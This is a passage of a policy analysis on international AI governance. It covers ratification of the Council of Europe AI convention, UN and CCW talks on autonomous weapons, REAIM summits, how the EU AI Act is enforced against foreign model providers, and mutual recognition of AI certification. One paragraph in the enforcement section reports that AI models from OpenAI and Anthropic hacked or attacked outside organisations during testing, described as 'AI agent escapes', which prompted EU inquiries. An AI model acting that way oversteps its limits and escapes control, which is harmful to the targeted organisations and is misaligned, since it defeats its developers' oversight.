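The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It has one so far, from the EU, which counts towards the five but not the three because the EU is not a member of the Council. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 other Council members that have signed, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Albania. The United States could provide only one of the four missing ratifications,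 so it can neither bring the convention into force by itself nor prevent it from taking effect.

The European Parliament approved the EU's participation by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. Paulo Cunha, the Portuguese member who led the work on it, argued in Dinheiro Vivo's *Do ponto de vista político, esta é uma espécie de Constituição* that the EU needed a treaty as well as its AI Act because there are no "technological islands", and Europeans cannot be safe behind their own rules if other countries have none. He named the United States and Britain as good examples and expected other continents to follow once Parliament had voted. By late October 2026 no other signatory had ratified.

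Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law". As Portfolio presents his argument, the convention is hard law in form because it is a treaty, but so far it works mainly as a signal. Governments improve their reputation by signing, and the text is flexible enough that signing does not force them to change their laws. According to Portfolio, they then hesitate to ratify because ratification can require parliamentary votes, legal reviews and new legislation. It would also start the work of the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually develop shared expectations about what the convention requires. Governments that treat AI as a matter of industry and security may not want that, particularly if their competitors have not accepted the same duties.

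The slow pace of ratification is weaker evidence for this account than it seems. The Council's convention on cybercrime, which needed the same number of ratifications, opened in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004. The AI convention would match that pace if it took effect around April 2027. When the AI convention had one ratification, from the EU, the cybercrime convention had four at the same stage, but three of those came from Croatia, Estonia and Hungary, which are now EU members covered by its single ratification. The United States took almost five years to ratify the cybercrime convention, so two years of inaction does not prove that it signed the AI convention only for show.

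Fear of the Conference of the Parties is also hard to believe as a general explanation, because the conference has so little power. On the day it signed, Norway volunteered to apply the convention to private companies, the most demanding option available. A government signing only for appearances would not have needed to do this. Norway has still not ratified, but slow domestic procedure seems a likelier cause than reluctance.

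Jimoh's description fits the United States better, although a change of government matters more there than his account suggests. American negotiators had made the treaty narrow enough to match the Biden administration's policy, but President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than five months after the United States signed the treaty. If the United States had ratified it by then, the treaty would have bound the new administration, once in force, to principles and risk procedures for the government's own use of AI. Because the United States had only signed, its only obligation was not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

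### How one state can block rules on autonomous weapons

The AI convention does not cover national defence, so governments discuss weapons elsewhere. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval once someone has activated it. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A drone that a person steers and fires remotely is not autonomous in this sense, and an autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. The laws of war already apply to all these weapons, so attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

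The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Most of its restrictions are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to accept.

The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state formally objects. Many states stay silent about a text that disappoints them, but a single objection blocks it, however many others are in favour. Supporters then have to keep removing whatever the objecting state dislikes, which gives the least willing government the most control over the wording. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* describes the usual result as a deal on a low common denominator.

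A state can avoid being bound by a new protocol by not accepting it. A state that blocks the protocol also stops other states from binding themselves in that forum. It probably does so because the protocol would affect it even if it did not join. Allies might refuse to supply parts or host the weapons, and the public might come to see the weapons as illegitimate.

The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient and that non-binding guidance is more useful than a new treaty on autonomous weapons. American officials have also claimed that autonomy can make attacks more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. Russia also says current law is sufficient. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target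 people directly, and restrict all others.

China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 paper to the weapons talks, it supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly. They would have to be lethal, operate with no human control from start to finish, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately and change their own behaviour by learning. Few weapons that an army would want have all these features, so China could support such a ban without giving up much. That makes it a shallow commitment in Downs and colleagues' sense.

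The UN General Assembly does not require consensus, and its resolutions on this subject are recommendations. Its votes show how few states oppose them.

| Year | For | Against | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | For | Against |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | Against | Against |
| 2026 (committee vote) | 163 | 5 | Against | Against |

The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report, whereas the 2026 resolution called for negotiations, so the change in the American vote reflects both a new government and a stronger request. *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reported that the five opponents in 2026 were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, which abstained in 2023, was not among them.

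### What happened at the 2026 Review Conference

The parties to the weapons convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for its Seventh Review Conference. A group of government experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

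About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and on the last night diplomats spent hours arguing over a few words. Ukraine, where both sides in the war rely heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

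The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group will develop the text and recommend its legal status. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quoted Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The same procedural disputes prevented the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing convention, while wars are killing more civilians.

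The consensus rule makes it hard to know how much Russia alone changed the result, although its obstruction was the most visible and most reports blame it. The United States also opposed binding rules, and governments that agree with a loud objector can say little themselves. If Russia had given way, the United States might have blocked the mandate itself, or might have let it pass and later declined to join.

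The opponents may have accepted a mandate because refusing one would have given the supporters a strong reason to leave and write a treaty among themselves. Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials want states to consider such a move. Two more years of talks keep the subject in a forum where the opponents have a veto. This is an inference about their motives, but it fits the outcome better than the idea that they were outmanoeuvred.

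### Military AI promises without legal force

If major powers objected only to binding rules, they should be more willing to accept political commitments. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started by the Netherlands and South Korea, are one way to test this. They cover military AI in general, including planning, logistics and intelligence as well as weapons. Each participant chooses whether to endorse the closing document, so no country can block it.

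At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries endorsed a general call for responsible use, including the United States and China. Russia did not take part. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more specific "Blueprint for Action", which included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States supported it, but China declined to endorse it. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, which set out principles such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and thorough testing. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

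Over three summits, the documents became more specific and the two leading military AI powers stopped endorsing them. The American withdrawal also followed a change of president, so the wording may not have been the cause. China declined in 2024 without a change of leadership. Making the documents non-binding was not enough to keep either country in. The American preference for non-binding guidance over a weapons treaty is harder to take at face value after the United States declined to endorse such guidance.

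### A weaker text or no text

Negotiators who weaken an agreement to attract a major power give something up immediately, in return for a ratification that may never come. A simple calculation shows when this is sensible. Suppose that a strong text would improve conduct by 1 for each unit of AI activity it covers, and that a weaker text would improve it by a fraction w. The major power accounts for a share m of all activity. It would never join the strong text, but it would ratify the weaker one with probability p, and everyone else would join either. The strong text then achieves 1 − m, and the weaker one achieves w(1 − m + pm) on average. The weaker text is better when

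w > (1 − m)/(1 − m + pm).

If the power accounts for half of all activity and is certain to ratify, the weaker text only has to keep more than half the original strength to be worthwhile. That threshold rises to about 83 percent if the chance of ratification is 20 percent, and to about 95 percent if the chance is 5 percent. If the power will never ratify, any weakening is a loss. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how quickly a concession loses its value as ratification becomes less likely.

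The private-sector option in the Council of Europe convention looks like a bad deal by this measure, at least for now. Companies develop and use most AI systems, so making their obligations optional probably removed much more than a fifth of the treaty's possible effect in countries that have no AI law of their own. The US is unlikely to ratify the treaty under an administration that has revoked the policy US negotiators used as a model for it.

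There are two reasons to judge the concession less harshly. First, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also wanted flexibility and might have stayed away without it. All three have signed but none has ratified, so their value to the treaty is still uncertain. Second, the harm depends on a country's existing laws. The EU lost almost nothing at home because the AI Act applies to companies anyway, but it lost a chance to secure similar protection abroad, which was why Cunha wanted a treaty. People in countries such as Georgia or Moldova, which had much less influence on the talks, have more to lose if their governments choose vague measures for companies.

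In the weapons talks, supporters of binding rules have kept their demands but have no treaty. This also has drawbacks. Meanwhile, armies are adding autonomous functions to their weapons, and the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain autonomous weapons that target people. A ban becomes harder to negotiate once many states own the weapons and have built their tactics around them. But the supporters have not yet accepted a narrow definition such as China's, which might have let governments claim they had solved the problem.

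Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate one without the opponents. In 1996 the same consensus forum produced only limited new rules on landmines, and a group of governments then negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside it, finishing in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European members have recently withdrawn. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a strong standard for around 100 countries, but few of them are leading producers, so its effect on the main arsenals would depend on stigma and on what its members refused to buy, sell or host.

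The expert group's recommendation is due by 2028 and will go back to the same 128 states under the same consensus rule. If the United States or Russia then rejects a binding protocol, its supporters will again have to choose between a political declaration that includes the major powers and a treaty that does not. REAIM's experience suggests the major powers might not endorse the declaration either.

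## What does the EU AI Act need from other countries?

A government can greatly weaken an AI treaty by refusing to join it. The EU AI Act is less vulnerable to this because it needs no other government's consent. Its reach abroad depends on whether developers in places like California or Hangzhou think European customers are worth the cost of following European rules. Help from other governments makes enforcement easier, and the EU can't do a few enforcement tasks without it.

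### How the Act reaches a company abroad

Article 2 covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is. The current wording, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, also covers a foreign company if someone uses its system's output in the EU. A firm in California that uses software to rank applicants for a job in Lyon therefore falls under the Act even if the software never leaves California. Supplying a product for free doesn't exempt a company, because Article 3 includes commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge".

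The Act excludes military and national security uses. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, and this second exclusion may determine the outcome of the Commission's first big cases.

International law gives states a lot of freedom to make rules for foreign companies that sell to their people, but much less freedom to enforce those rules abroad. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may therefore fine a Chinese company from Brussels, but it may not send inspectors to the company's offices in China without China's permission.

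The Act partly solves this by requiring a foreign company to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a high-risk AI system (Article 22) or a general-purpose model (Article 54) there. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that the EU already required such representatives in its data-protection law, the GDPR, and in several other laws. Under Article 54, a model provider's representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and passes information to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. A representative that suspects the provider of breaking the Act must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why.

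Article 54 exempts developers from appointing a representative if they release a model under a free licence and publish its weights (the numbers it learned in training), unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

### What model providers must do

Article 53 sets duties on documentation, copyright and training data for general-purpose models. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that concern the Commission, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

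These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that investigators therefore have to check when a company released each model as well as who made it.

Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which turn these general duties into specific steps. Independent experts wrote the code for general-purpose models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. A company that follows the code can point to it as evidence of compliance, and the Commission must take the company's commitments under the code into account when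 it sets a fine. Under Article 55, a provider of a systemic-risk model that neither adheres to a code nor meets a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

### What happens if a foreign provider ignores a request?

Suppose a company in Hangzhou sells Europeans access to a powerful model over the internet. It has no office, staff or bank account in the EU. The AI Office wants to know how the company tested the model for dangerous abilities.

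The Office may start with an informal "structured dialogue". The Commission can then send a formal request, which must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The provider or its representative must reply. If the company appointed a representative, the Commission can get copies of the technical documents without help from China. If the company did not appoint one, it has already broken the Act.

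Accounts differ on what happens if a company ignores a request from the Commission. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a second request, with a fine if the company ignores that too. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, an analysis by lawyers, treats ignoring one request as enough. Article 101 supports the lawyers' reading, because it allows a fine for failing to comply with a request and does not mention a second. But Article 91 requires the Commission to warn only about fines for bad answers, not for failing to reply, so a careful Commission would probably send another letter before asking a court to uphold a fine.

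If a company does not respond, the Commission also has a reason to examine the model itself. Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model if it lacks sufficient information, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. Its testers could buy ordinary access and send the model thousands of prompts without the company's cooperation. They would learn a lot about what the model does for customers, but less about how it behaves without its safety filters or what the company knew before release.

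They would need access to the company's own computers for that. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, allows the European Commission to demand access to the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, along with any other access that the provider's employees have. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, had told the Commission in April that the draft rules needed "significant improvements". These powers don't help if the company refuses, because the weights are on servers that the Commission cannot enter.

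The Chinese government could order the company to cooperate or forbid it from doing so. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, so a company that wanted to comply with an EU request might need the Chinese government's permission first.

The Commission can still act against the model in Europe. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can order a provider to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is a risk of serious damage and the initial evidence points to a breach. The Hangzhou company might ignore these measures too, but European businesses that have built the model into their products would find that much harder.

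Regulators can also act through app stores. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority questioned DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, about its chatbot. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and in the same week the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The Commission took a similar approach when an EU ban on AI systems that create non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026. That day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about such apps.

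A withdrawal order achieves much less if the company has published the weights. People across Europe will already have copies, which they can run without the company.

Imposing a fine takes longest. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the end of the offence to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

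Collecting a fine inside the EU is routine. The EU's founding treaties make Commission fines enforceable through national courts, so officials can seize a company's bank balance or office. They might also be able to seize money that European customers owe the Hangzhou company. Courts outside the EU generally do not collect another government's fines. California's statute on foreign money judgments, for example, excludes fines and other penalties.

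Data-protection authorities have already faced this problem. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU, more than €90 million in total. Clearview said European law did not apply to it. In 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that the authorities had found no way to enforce their decisions.

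| Task | What the Commission can do inside the EU | What it cannot do there |
|---|---|---|
| Get documents | Ask the EU representative for copies | Search the company's offices abroad |
| Test the model | Buy access like any customer | Inspect weights on foreign servers |
| Stop sales | Order a withdrawal and rely on European businesses to respect it | Shut down the service abroad or recall published weights |
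| Collect a fine | Seize assets through national courts | Seize assets abroad without a foreign court's help |

### What the Act depends on and what only helps

A foreign provider can comply, leave the EU, or stay and ignore the rules. Let R be its yearly profit in the EU and C the yearly cost of complying. If it ignores the rules, let q be the chance that the Commission acts against it in a given year, in which case it loses that year's EU profit and pays a fine of F. Complying earns R − C, leaving earns nothing, and ignoring the rules earns (1 − q)R − qF on average. The company therefore complies when

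C ≤ R and C ≤ q(R + F).

Suppose that R is €100 million, q is 20 percent and F is €150 million, which is 3 percent of a €5 billion turnover. The company will comply if compliance costs no more than €50 million a year. If it has no European assets and would never pay the fine, F is zero and the limit falls to €20 million. In this illustrative example, foreign help in collecting fines could therefore raise the limit by €30 million a year. Without that help, the Commission could still return the limit to €50 million by raising the chance of action to 50 percent, even if it never collected a fine.

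If complying with the Act costs a company more than its European sales are worth, the company does better to leave the market, and foreign cooperation on fines will not change that. The Act therefore depends on European sales being worth more than the cost of compliance, and on the Commission acting often enough that companies do worse by ignoring the rules. Foreign cooperation increases the penalties companies can expect for breaking the rules and helps the Commission find out about breaches.

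However, the calculation only covers whether companies obey. The Act is also meant to protect Europeans from harm, and shutting a company out of the European market does not always protect them. If a company withdrew a dangerous model from Europe, criminals elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital. To prevent this, the EU would need the company's home government to act, or the company to apply the same precautions everywhere.

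### Do companies apply EU rules worldwide?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in 2012 that companies often apply EU rules everywhere, and she called this the "Brussels effect". A company that must follow EU rules to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than two. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already follow them want their local competitors to do the same.

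Bradford gave five conditions for the Brussels effect. The EU's market must be large, its regulators must be capable, and its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. Companies must be unable to avoid the rules by moving, which is why rules on consumer products spread further than rules on capital. Making a separate version for Europe must also be difficult or expensive.

AI meets the last condition only partly. Training a leading model is so expensive that no developer would train a separate one for Europe, so a rule that changed how developers train or test models would affect users everywhere. After training, a company can easily treat Europe differently by labelling AI-generated images only for European users, switching off a feature there or releasing a model there later.

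The list of companies that signed the code of practice is the most visible evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are all on it, as Arab48 reported. Meta refused in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the first list, published in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. (The more than 180 organisations that Help Net Security mentions signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

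Signing the code shows that a company wants an accepted way to comply in Europe, but it is weak evidence that the EU changed what the company does elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks for testing dangerous abilities in 2023, before the Act became law, and the code's safety chapter resembles them. On safety testing, these companies probably influenced the EU at least as much as it influenced them. Much of the chapter may be shallow for them in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it requires little that they were not already doing.

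The duty to publish a summary of training data is a better test, because few developers were publishing one voluntarily. Anyone can read a published summary, so compliance in Europe would automatically benefit people elsewhere. But according to Euractiv, many developers have published only cursory information, and some have published nothing. The rule has not yet fully worked in Europe, so it cannot have had much effect abroad.

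Critics of EU regulation point to products that arrived late. Google opened its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, two months after most other countries. OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived in February 2025, almost three months after its American launch. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025. Meta went further in 2024 and excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its Llama 3.2 models that can process images.

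These cases are poor evidence against the AI Act. Its duties for model providers had not begun when the delays occurred. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, and data-protection questions held up Bard. The cases do show that companies can treat Europe separately, which weakens the Brussels effect for features and release dates. Most of the delays lasted months and ended with a launch, so these companies apparently decided that the European market was worth the trouble. Meta's exclusion is the clearest case of a company choosing otherwise, though it applied to only one group of models.

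There is some evidence that governments are copying the EU. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI and requires some large foreign companies to appoint a local representative, though its fines are much smaller than the EU's. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, predicted that countries unwilling to regulate AI would soon change their minds because of the risk of serious incidents. If they do, accidents may have influenced them more than the EU did.

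Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, who studied a draft of the Act in 2022, expected its effect abroad to be strongest among large American companies selling high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Nobody can test this yet, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028.

### Enforcement since August 2026

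The AI Office sent its first requests for information three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on the 26th. Each was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler says was misleading.

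In one set of requests, the Commission asked about safety, including how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It sent the other set to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq reported that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. Virkkunen told TVN24 that about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, so 30 is more likely the approximate total for both sets. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

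The Commission then hardened its public statements. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every necessary step to make companies comply. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

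The incidents behind these statements happened during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission had asked both companies in October for details, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. People familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

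The case may depend on the Act's exclusion of testing before release. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 2 makes that doubtful for a model that a company has never offered in Europe. The companies could argue that the Act did not apply to their experiments. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents showed a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's argument is stronger for model versions that were already on the European market when the incidents occurred.

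The Commission has also gained stronger powers over some AI systems, rather than the models behind them. In July 2026 the EU put the AI Office in charge of systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the new Articles 75a to 75d allow inspections, binding commitments and penalties that accumulate daily. The Commission published draft procedures for these cases on 12 October and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. Inspectors can use these powers at a company's offices in Dublin or Paris, but not at its San Francisco headquarters.

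By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any fine, model restriction or formal proceedings against a model provider under the Act, or reported that any company had refused to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have large European businesses to lose, so the calculation above would predict their replies. A Chinese developer with few European assets would be a harder test, but the Commission has not said which of the Chinese companies replied.

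## Will one country accept another's AI tests and certificates?

The European Commission can investigate a foreign AI developer without accepting any other government's tests. Companies that export regulated products depend more on recognition of foreign tests, because importing countries often require tests at their own laboratories. According to the European Commission's *Survey on Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs)* (2023), this testing takes exporters time and money and burdens small companies most.

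### Four degrees of recognition

Suppose a Canadian company makes a medical scanner that uses AI to find tumours and wants to sell it in the EU. How much testing and certification it has to repeat depends on what the EU accepts.

| What the EU accepts | What the company saves | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The same technical standards as Canada | Designing a separate version for Europe | Pay for European tests and a European certificate |
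| Canadian test reports | Repeating the laboratory tests | Have a European body review the reports and issue a certificate |
| Certificates from Canadian assessment bodies | Dealing with a second assessor | Meet European rules as well as Canadian ones |
| Canadian rules as equivalent to its own | Meeting a second set of rules | Complete any formalities, such as registration |

Most of the EU's mutual recognition agreements accept checks by foreign assessment bodies. *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?*, a paper from the Brussels trade think tank ECIPE, explains that the exporting country designates the bodies and the importing country lets them check products against the importing country's law. Governments rarely accept foreign rules as equivalent, because that lets another country's legislature decide what risks their public takes. Australia and New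 Zealand do it for most goods, but their legal systems and safety rules were already similar.

Signing an agreement does not guarantee that regulators will use it. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998, and the preamble to the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* makes recognition conditional on "confidence in the continued reliability of the other Party's conformity assessments". American regulators never gained that confidence for electrical safety or medical devices, so those parts did not work. The part on medicine factory inspections became useful only after the two sides rewrote it in 2017. ECIPE's *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* projected that wider recognition would cut trade costs by 2 to 6 percent and raise US exports to the EU by $11 billion to $32.5 billion, assuming that regulators cooperate.

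### Article 39 and the missing agreement

Article 39 of the EU AI Act lets assessment bodies outside the EU certify high-risk AI systems for the European market. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, the EU must have an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must meet the requirements for European assessors in Article 31 or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". Article 31 includes requirements on competence, confidentiality and independence from the companies under assessment. The EU "may" authorise a body that meets both conditions, but it does not have to.

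The EU has mutual recognition agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, according to the European Commission's *Results of the EU Survey on Conformity Assessment*. Each covers listed sectors. The one with Japan, for example, covers electrical products, telecommunications equipment, medicines and laboratory practice. The EU has not announced an AI chapter in any of the seven, so Article 39 has no agreement to apply to yet. The preamble to the Act says the Commission should pursue such agreements.

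A foreign body that already certifies machines for Europe could not simply add AI to its work. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) examine how the skills an assessor needs depend on the procedure that applies to the system. The EU is also short of its own assessors, and the European Commission cited delays in appointing national authorities and assessment bodies when it proposed amending the AI Act.

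The missing agreement matters less because the Act requires few outside assessments. Under Article 43, providers check most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, including software that ranks job applicants or grades students. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has fully applied approved European standards or specifications. AI inside products such as medical devices is assessed under the product's existing procedure, which often requires an outside body. A foreign company that needs a certificate can hire an assessor inside the EU, so without recognition it pays more but can still sell there.

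### The standards that are not ready

Harmonised standards may save exporters more than foreign assessors would. The Commission asks European standards organisations to turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, regulators presume that systems that follow it meet the requirements it covers. A company in Toronto or Seoul can then design to one document and, in many cases, certify its own system.

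Companies cannot avoid the high-risk rules by applying the standards and assessing their products themselves. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that some manufacturers had argued this meant a product was no longer high-risk, and that the Commission's draft of May 2026 rejected that argument.

The Commission ordered the AI standards in 2023, and the committee writing them missed its original 2025 deadline. In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Commission vice-president Virkkunen defended postponing the high-risk rules, saying that the standards and guidelines had to be ready first. The unfinished standards are a real problem, but large American and European technology companies had also lobbied for weaker rules, so the delay served more than one purpose. A committee member wrote in Digi.no's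 *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* that the standards would make compliance clearer but not easier.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also allow wider use of outside technical specifications under certain conditions, which could help foreign companies if theirs qualified. Foreign companies can send experts to the drafting groups through European subsidiaries, but since 2022 EU law has reserved the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests to the national standards bodies of European countries. The drafting is also hard to follow from outside, a problem the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised with the Commission in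 November, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, cannot fill the gap. American, Chinese and European experts all worked on it, so it gives companies in rival jurisdictions a common vocabulary. But its auditors check how a company assigns responsibility and handles risk, and a well-managed company can still sell an unsafe system. The certificate creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, and the European committee has been writing its own quality-management standard.

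### What trade law asks of regulators

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade puts some pressure on governments to recognise foreign rules and test results. Article 2.4 requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Article 2.7 requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign regulations as equivalent. Article 6 requires them to accept foreign assessment results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives the same assurance as their own. It also encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements.

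Article 2.4 is the strictest of these. In 2002 Peru won a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one species even though an international food standard allowed Peru's species to be sold under that name with a qualifier. A government could try the same argument against European AI standards that depart from ISO/IEC 42001. The EU would probably answer that a management standard cannot protect people's safety and rights, and that answer looks strong. Articles 2.7 and 6 let the importing country decide whether it is satisfied, so a regulator that seriously considers a request and refuses it has usually met its obligations.

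The agreement also covers only goods. An AI scanner falls under it, but a chatbot that Europeans use over the internet is probably a service. The WTO's services agreement allows members to recognise one another's standards but does not require them to. The most capable AI systems reach customers mainly online, so the goods agreement's stronger duties probably don't apply to them.

### What the testing institutes have done together

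Governments have cooperated more on methods of testing AI than on accepting each other's results. In November 2024, institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its mission statement (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations". Most of them cannot allow a product onto the market or ban it, but the EU's AI Office is also a regulator.

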